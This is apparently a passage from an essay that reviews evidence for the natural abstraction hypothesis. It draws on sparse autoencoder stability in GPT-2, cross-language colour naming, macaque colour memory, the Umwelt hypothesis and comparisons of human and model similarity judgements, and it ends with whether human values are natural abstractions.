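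Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known directions, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but entries for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding directions into a plane is enough to cause instability, though not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2.

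Removing the stable entries damaged the rebuilt representations and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries more often responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words.

Gerasimov and colleagues also ran the analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few entries were stable, but many still scored high on an automatic test of whether entries have clear explanations. So recurrence is better evidence that an entry reflects something the network learned than a plausible explanation is.

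But the share of stable entries depends on the type of autoencoder. The standard type in this experiment, TopK, keeps a fixed number of entries active, here 64. An older type, which penalises activity instead of fixing the number of active entries, had 81% stable entries and almost no unstable ones at a similar level of activity, though it rebuilt the representations less accurately. Both types were applied to the same GPT-2 model, so the difference must come from the autoencoder.

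The entries an autoencoder learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues compared small dictionaries with larger ones. Some entries in a larger dictionary captured something the smaller one had missed, while others resembled entries it already had. They also trained autoencoders on the dictionaries themselves, and these could split a single entry into several simpler ones that people could interpret.

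This might happen because training pushes the autoencoder to use few entries. A small dictionary might describe a robin with two entries, "bird" and "red breast". A larger one can use a single entry, "robin". Training therefore favors adding "robin" even if the language model treats robins only as birds with red breasts. Paulo and Belrose describe a related problem, in which an entry for words that start with L may stay inactive for "lion" because "lion" has its own entry.

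Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective. It is much like choosing the number of clusters, where the data don't determine whether to stop at birds or divide them further into robins and sparrows. "Robin" isn't an arbitrary grouping just because we have this choice, but we can't get a network's list of concepts from a single dictionary.

I therefore think the regions that dictionaries cover depend mostly on the network, but their exact division into entries depends partly on the tool. If two dictionaries for the same network share only 42% of their entries, a similar figure for two different networks might mean that the networks agree as closely as the method can detect. Before comparing networks, researchers need to measure how consistent the tool's own results are, as Mahner and colleagues did.

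### The same picture from different networks

Two networks can also produce the same output in different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so one can also display any neuron's output across all pixel positions as a picture.

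Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the site bred variations from them. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train other networks to reproduce some of the resulting images, such as a skull.

The networks' outputs were nearly identical, but their internal structures were very different. In the Picbreeder skull network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. Changing single weights in the trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't correspond to meaningful features like these. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network computes one thing, such as the skull's symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one part of the picture disturbs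 others that ought to be independent.

This shows that identical behaviour doesn't guarantee identical concepts. It is consistent with the earlier result about language models with identical outputs, which concerns only their final representations. A network that outputs one colour per pixel can compute that colour in many ways.

The result may not apply directly to large networks. The trained networks learned from a single picture, so the mouth never moved and nothing rewarded them for treating it as a separate part. Huh and colleagues' argument for convergence is about networks with many tasks. The comparison also changed more than the training procedure. Picbreeder's visitors weren't aiming for a skull when they started, and their choices may have favoured networks whose parts varied in meaningful ways.

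Looking at single neurons and weights is also just one way to describe a network. If the trained network represented the mouth by a combination of neurons, the mouth would not be visible in any single neuron, and opening it might require changing many weights together. Dictionaries can cover the same region even when their individual entries seem to disagree, and the same might be true of neurons.

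Mahner and colleagues cite the experiment among work that questions how far networks converge. Their own results suggest partial convergence, since networks trained by gradient descent on many photographs shared some dimensions but differed in much of their organisation. A more direct test would be to train small networks on many skulls, some with open mouths and some with closed, and check whether each network develops a single direction that moves the mouth.

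## Comparisons between people, animals and machines

Even if many networks come to share some concepts, these may not be the concepts people use. The human-compatibility part of the natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that people use them too, which assumes that people share concepts with one another. Colour names are a harder test of that assumption than the birds that Mayr and the Arfak hunters agreed about, because hues, unlike the species in a forest, have no gaps between them.

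### Colour names in 110 languages

In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay claimed that all languages draw their basic colour words from the same 11 categories. They had data on only 20 languages, usually from one speaker each, and all the speakers they tested also knew English. Fieldworkers for the World Color Survey later collected much better data by asking speakers of 110 unwritten languages, an average of 24 per language, to name 330 coloured chips.

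In *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, Kay and Regier (2003) used the survey to test whether colour words from different languages cluster. To measure the distances between words, they placed the chips in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances are meant to match how different two colours look to people. They reduced each word to a single point, roughly the average position of the chips it names. For every word, they then found the closest word in each other language and added up the distances.

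To see what chance would produce, they rotated each language's words around the hue circle by a random amount. This kept the spacing between words within a language but removed any match between languages. The real total was smaller than the total from any of 1,000 such rotations. The words also clustered near the colours named in English. The 11 chips at the centres of the English colour terms had an average of 153 speakers' words each, compared with 61 for the other chips.

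But the vocabularies also differ. Most languages in the survey have one word for both green and blue, and almost all group pink with red and orange with yellow. *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity* (Lindsey and Brown, 2009) sorts 2,367 of the speakers into three to six naming systems that recur around the world, and finds several of these systems among speakers of the same language.

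*Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that the average Hadza speaker in Tanzania could name only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and that each tile received about eight different names. Even so, when a speaker gave several tiles the same name, those tiles usually shared a category in other languages too. Of the speakers' colour groups, 74% fell within one of the supposedly universal categories. I wouldn't put much weight on that figure alone, because a word used for only one or two tiles can easily fit inside a broad category by chance.

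Wentworth expects that two people who both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different versions of it. Colour concepts don't seem to work like that. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has a boundary between two colour words where English has none. Kay and Regier describe experiments in which Berinmo speakers remembered colour differences better across the Berinmo boundary but not across the English one, and English speakers showed the reverse. The experiments tested memory, so the difference seems to go beyond vocabulary. This is a possible answer to the objection that the hypothesis is about concepts rather than words, and that people can distinguish colours they have no names for.

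### Colour words as compression

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, try to explain both the common pattern and the variation. They suppose that a speaker has a slightly blurred idea of a colour and chooses a word for it, and that a listener uses the word to work out what the colour was. A vocabulary's complexity is the information that the word carries about the speaker's idea, I(M; W). Its accuracy is the information that the word carries about the colour, I(W; U). An efficient vocabulary makes

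I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

as small as possible, where β says how much accuracy is worth relative to simplicity.

This favours some categories over others. Suppose there are only four colours, all equally common, arranged in a circle in the order red, yellow, green, blue. A speaker who sees one of them gives it a probability of 1/2 and each of its neighbours 1/4. A language with one word for red and yellow and another for green and blue has a complexity of 1 bit and an accuracy of about 0.19 bits. If the language instead pairs red with green and yellow with blue, the complexity is still 1 bit but the accuracy is 0, because either word leaves all four colours equally likely.

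Without the blur, both languages would have an accuracy of 1 bit. So words for neighbouring colours score better under the theory only because it starts with information about which colours people confuse. Zaslavsky and colleagues take that information from CIELAB, so human colour vision is part of the explanation from the beginning.

All the languages came close to the best possible trade-off, with β only slightly above 1. To check whether any sensible vocabulary would do as well, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language's system by rotating it around the hue circle. In 93% of languages, the real system was more efficient than every variant. Small changes in β also explained much of the variation between languages, because a slightly higher β gives more weight to accuracy, which requires more categories.

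One of the theory's predictions is clearly wrong: that a yellow category should appear first, followed by black, white and red. The simplest vocabularies in the survey have words for black, white and red but no dominant word for yellow. The predictions also depend on how often people need to talk about each colour, which Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated from the naming data. When they assumed that every colour comes up equally often, the average mismatch between predicted and real vocabularies rose from 0.18 to 0.39, where 0 is a perfect match.

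Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one is shown a colour and has to communicate it to the other. The networks' vocabularies had much the same combinations of complexity and accuracy as human languages. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour naming doesn't depend on human biology. That may be true of efficiency, but equally efficient languages can have different categories. In the four-colour example, a language that pairs yellow with green and blue with red is exactly as efficient as the one that pairs red with yellow.

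### The same colour vision without language

Macaques have nearly the same colour vision as people but no language. If human vision alone produced the common colour categories, macaques should have them too. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, tested this with four macaques over 209,456 trials. A monkey saw a coloured disc, waited, then had to pick the same colour from four options. The 64 colours were evenly spaced around a circle in CIELUV, another colour space meant to match human perception.

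The test uses mistakes in colour memory to identify categories. If someone has a category centred on orange, they will tend to remember both reddish and yellowish oranges as closer to that centre than they were. In earlier experiments, English speakers' mistakes pointed to four such centres, while the monkeys' mistakes seemed to point to two, a peach colour and a teal.

But the monkeys' categories came from the colour space. Suppose the 64 colours aren't evenly spaced, and several that look almost identical are crowded together near teal. A monkey that makes a mistake near teal will more often choose one of these colours, because there are more of them to choose. Garside and colleagues could distinguish this from a real category because a category makes confusions lopsided. People mistake an outlying colour for a central one more often than the reverse, whereas uneven spacing makes mistakes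 in both directions equally likely.

On average, uneven spacing of the colours explained the monkeys' confusions better than categories did. When Garside and colleagues reanalysed data from people, they found signs of both, and categories explained the largest effect. One monkey had its own category, for pea green, so the method can detect a category. The objection to natural abstractions applies here, because researchers found the same two clusters in several observers, and the clusters came from how the researchers had spaced the colours.

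Garside and colleagues think language is a plausible reason that people agree on colour categories and monkeys don't. A study of four monkeys can't establish that, since people and macaques also differ in other ways. But the result suggests that vision alone isn't enough to produce agreement. I think human vision makes some groupings of colours more practical than others, and people settle on the same few because they have to talk to each other. Neither step requires the categories to exist in light. This makes colour a poor example of a natural abstraction, even though people around the world largely agree on colour categories.

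### The Umwelt hypothesis

Bees can't see red, but they can see ultraviolet, including patterns on flowers that are invisible to us. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word "Umwelt" for the part of the world that a particular organism can sense and act on. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that a system's Umwelt determines its representations. They say that an organism's Umwelt depends on its surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply, and that a neural network's depends on its architecture, data and training objective. On this view, two systems' representations agree to the extent that these constraints overlap.

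Bosch and colleagues contrast this with universality, the view that all sufficiently capable systems converge on one best representation. They take universality to imply that any differences are just errors particular to each system. They predict instead that differences will be systematic and will suit each system's needs. Suppose we trained five networks to find flowers in ultraviolet images and five to recognise household objects in ordinary photographs. If the differences were only such errors, two flower networks would differ from each other as much as from the household networks. If Bosch and colleagues are right, the networks should form two groups, one for each task.

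Their evidence comes from three kinds of comparison:

- **Between species:** Mantis shrimp have sixteen types of light receptor where people have three, some migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, and the Bogong moth has visual neurons that serve as a star compass. Patterns of connectivity in the brain also reflect how closely species are related.
- **Between people:** Learning to read can produce a new specialised area in the brain, and so can long childhood experience with Pokémon.
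- **Between people and networks:** Vision networks often rely on texture where people rely on shape, and networks that perform better don't necessarily match the brain better.

These differences are not random, but much of the evidence about species concerns senses rather than concepts. A moth that steers by the stars and a person who steers by a map might still both represent the direction of travel. Bosch and colleagues accept that all animals may share some representations, such as that of a solid obstacle, which an animal could detect by sight, touch, whiskers or echoes. We would expect this from the mathematics of natural latents, because several separate sources provide the same fact about the obstacle.

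I think the best reply for universality is that many of these differences come from a lack of information. A bee can't distinguish shades of red because its eyes don't respond to them, and Huh and colleagues' argument for convergence covers only observations that lose no information. A bee and a person might then each know part of the same structure, and a better-equipped observer could learn both parts. Universality also doesn't require differences to be random. Two small networks that lack the capacity for fine detail may both leave out the same details.

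So finding two groups of networks wouldn't refute universality. The evidence against it would be stronger if the groups stayed apart when all ten networks had the same rich data and much more capacity, but kept their separate goals. Bosch and colleagues expect the groups to stay apart. They say a bee with a larger brain and more data still wouldn't have human representations, but they don't think debating such cases helps explain the differences we observe between species. That may be fair for neuroscience, but the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on those cases, because it is supposed to cover AI systems with far more capacity than any animal.

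Their own hypothesis has the opposite weakness. It lists so many constraints that someone could explain anything two systems share by finding an overlapping constraint. To make it testable, they need to specify in advance which constraints matter and how much agreement each should produce.

### Whether models judge similarity as people do

Researchers often compare people with models by asking both to judge similarity. In a study reported in 2025, Changde Du and colleagues showed language and multimodal models three objects at a time, asked which was the odd one out, and collected 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects. They could summarise the answers with 66 dimensions, many of which people could interpret, and the objects fell into groups much like those in human judgements. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) also reports agreement between models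 and people.

*Aligned Machine* (2026) found much less agreement when it tested embedding models against people's comparative judgements about images and texts. Models that handle both agreed with people on 58.5–63.5% of comparisons between images and 51.5–56.1% of comparisons between an image and a text. They did worst on comparisons between texts, where some fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing if each comparison offered two options.

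The percentages for images and for texts each come from only 100 comparisons, so each could easily be off by about ten points. The image–text figures are more reliable because they come from 672 comparisons. Every model did best on images and worst on texts, but they all faced the same questions, so one unusual set of texts could have lowered every model's text score.

We also need to know how often people agree with each other. Suppose each person gives the more popular of two answers 80% of the time, independently of everyone else. Two people will then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons, and a model that agreed with them 63% of the time would be nearly as good as another person. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compares how people and models rate sentences, including idioms and sarcastic remarks, on 40 questions.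 It uses the agreement between two random groups of people as an upper limit for the models. Bosch and colleagues say that models in recent comparisons with the brain rarely reach limits of this kind, so people share something that the models lack.

Human judgements of similarity also change with the occasion, as Goodman argued. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites Amos Tversky's 1977 finding that people may say a is more like b than b is like a. Cosine similarity can't reproduce this asymmetry, because it gives the same number in both directions. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that a fixed map of objects can still predict human judgements very well if each dimension is stretched or shrunk to suit the context. This is the same as changing the units of wing length and mass. A low score may therefore mean that a model has the same dimensions as people but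 weights them differently, which is a smaller disagreement than having different concepts.

People and networks also differ in this way over texture and shape, but this difference can change how a network classifies things. Given a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people usually see a cat, while many vision networks label it an elephant. Training seems to affect which feature a network relies on. Bosch and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which networks came to rely on shape after training on images chosen to imitate how human vision develops. This supports the idea that agreement follows shared constraints, but it also shows that people and networks can classify things alike because researchers made the networks' training more like human experience.

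### Learning from human data

A simpler possible explanation for most of the agreement between people and models is that the models learned from us. People write the text that language models train on. People also choose what to photograph, where to stand and what to centre in the frame, and their cameras record the band of light that human eyes can see. They name the object categories that many vision networks must recognise. Bosch and colleagues therefore describe current networks as living in a human-centred Umwelt.

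This objection applies especially to Du and colleagues' result. A language model that groups robins with sparrows may have learned to do so from the many sentences that call both birds. We would expect the same answers whether "bird" is a natural abstraction or just a popular word. The objection also applies to agreement between vision networks and language models. They agree mostly on broad categories, and the agreement nearly disappears when the comparison uses the closest neighbours in a very large gallery.

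The objection doesn't show that the concepts are arbitrary. Quine's evolutionary argument gives some reason to think that human categories fit the world where our survival depended on them, so a model that copies our categories may be copying real ones. But the model's agreement with us is then not independent evidence for those categories, just as a newspaper that reprints a story doesn't confirm it.

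To separate the explanations, researchers need cases where human categories differ from the structure of the data. The everyday category "fish" is a good example because it isn't a complete branch of the evolutionary tree. A model trained only on unlabeled DNA sequences should place a lungfish closer to a cow than to a trout if it learns how species are related by descent, while a model trained on everyday English should often group the lungfish with other fish. If the DNA model still found the human category, human text couldn't be the reason.

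Colour words allow a different test. Researchers could train otherwise identical language models on text from a language that separates green from blue and on text from one that doesn't. If each model's colour categories followed its language, the categories would have come from the text. Adding instrument measurements of light might then make the two models' categories more similar, which would suggest that one set of categories fits the physical data better than others.

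Human selection is harder to remove from photographs, since someone has to decide where even an automatic camera goes. One could compare networks trained on ordinary photographs with networks trained on images from randomly placed cameras, and on sonar or ultraviolet recordings of the same places. If agreement with people fell steadily as human selection was removed, the selection was probably producing much of it. If concepts such as "tree" appeared in all the networks, that would be much stronger evidence for natural abstractions than the existing comparisons provide. The networks would also need different architectures and tasks, because a shared design could produce agreement by itself.

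For some practical purposes, such as finding the concept "tree" in a language model, it makes little difference whether the model learned the concept from the world or copied it from people. The difference matters more if developers begin to train systems mainly on simulations, scientific instruments or the systems' own experience. Those systems should still learn the concepts that any learner would get from the world, but they might not learn any concepts that earlier models had copied from people.

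### Values and the things people value

Alignment researchers also want to know whether natural abstractions extend to human values. Wentworth distinguishes the values themselves from their inputs, which are the things people care about, such as trees, other people and perhaps liberty. He once gave a probability of about 70% that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that these inputs are natural abstractions, and he later raised it to at least 85%. He corrected a summary of his work in which the 70% referred to values, and said he was more uncertain whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction.

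Two people can understand liberty in much the same way and still disagree about how much of it to give up for safety. They need some shared concept of liberty to have that disagreement. Wentworth says he thinks values are not a natural abstraction mainly because they differ so much between cultures.

His 85% is a personal judgement, and the experiments on people and models, which mostly concern visible objects and simple qualities such as colour, don't yet provide a way to check it. Liberty has no obvious counterpart to a bird's skeleton or DNA, which biologists can examine without asking anyone what the word "bird" means. A model might also represent liberty exactly as people do without that concept affecting what it does.
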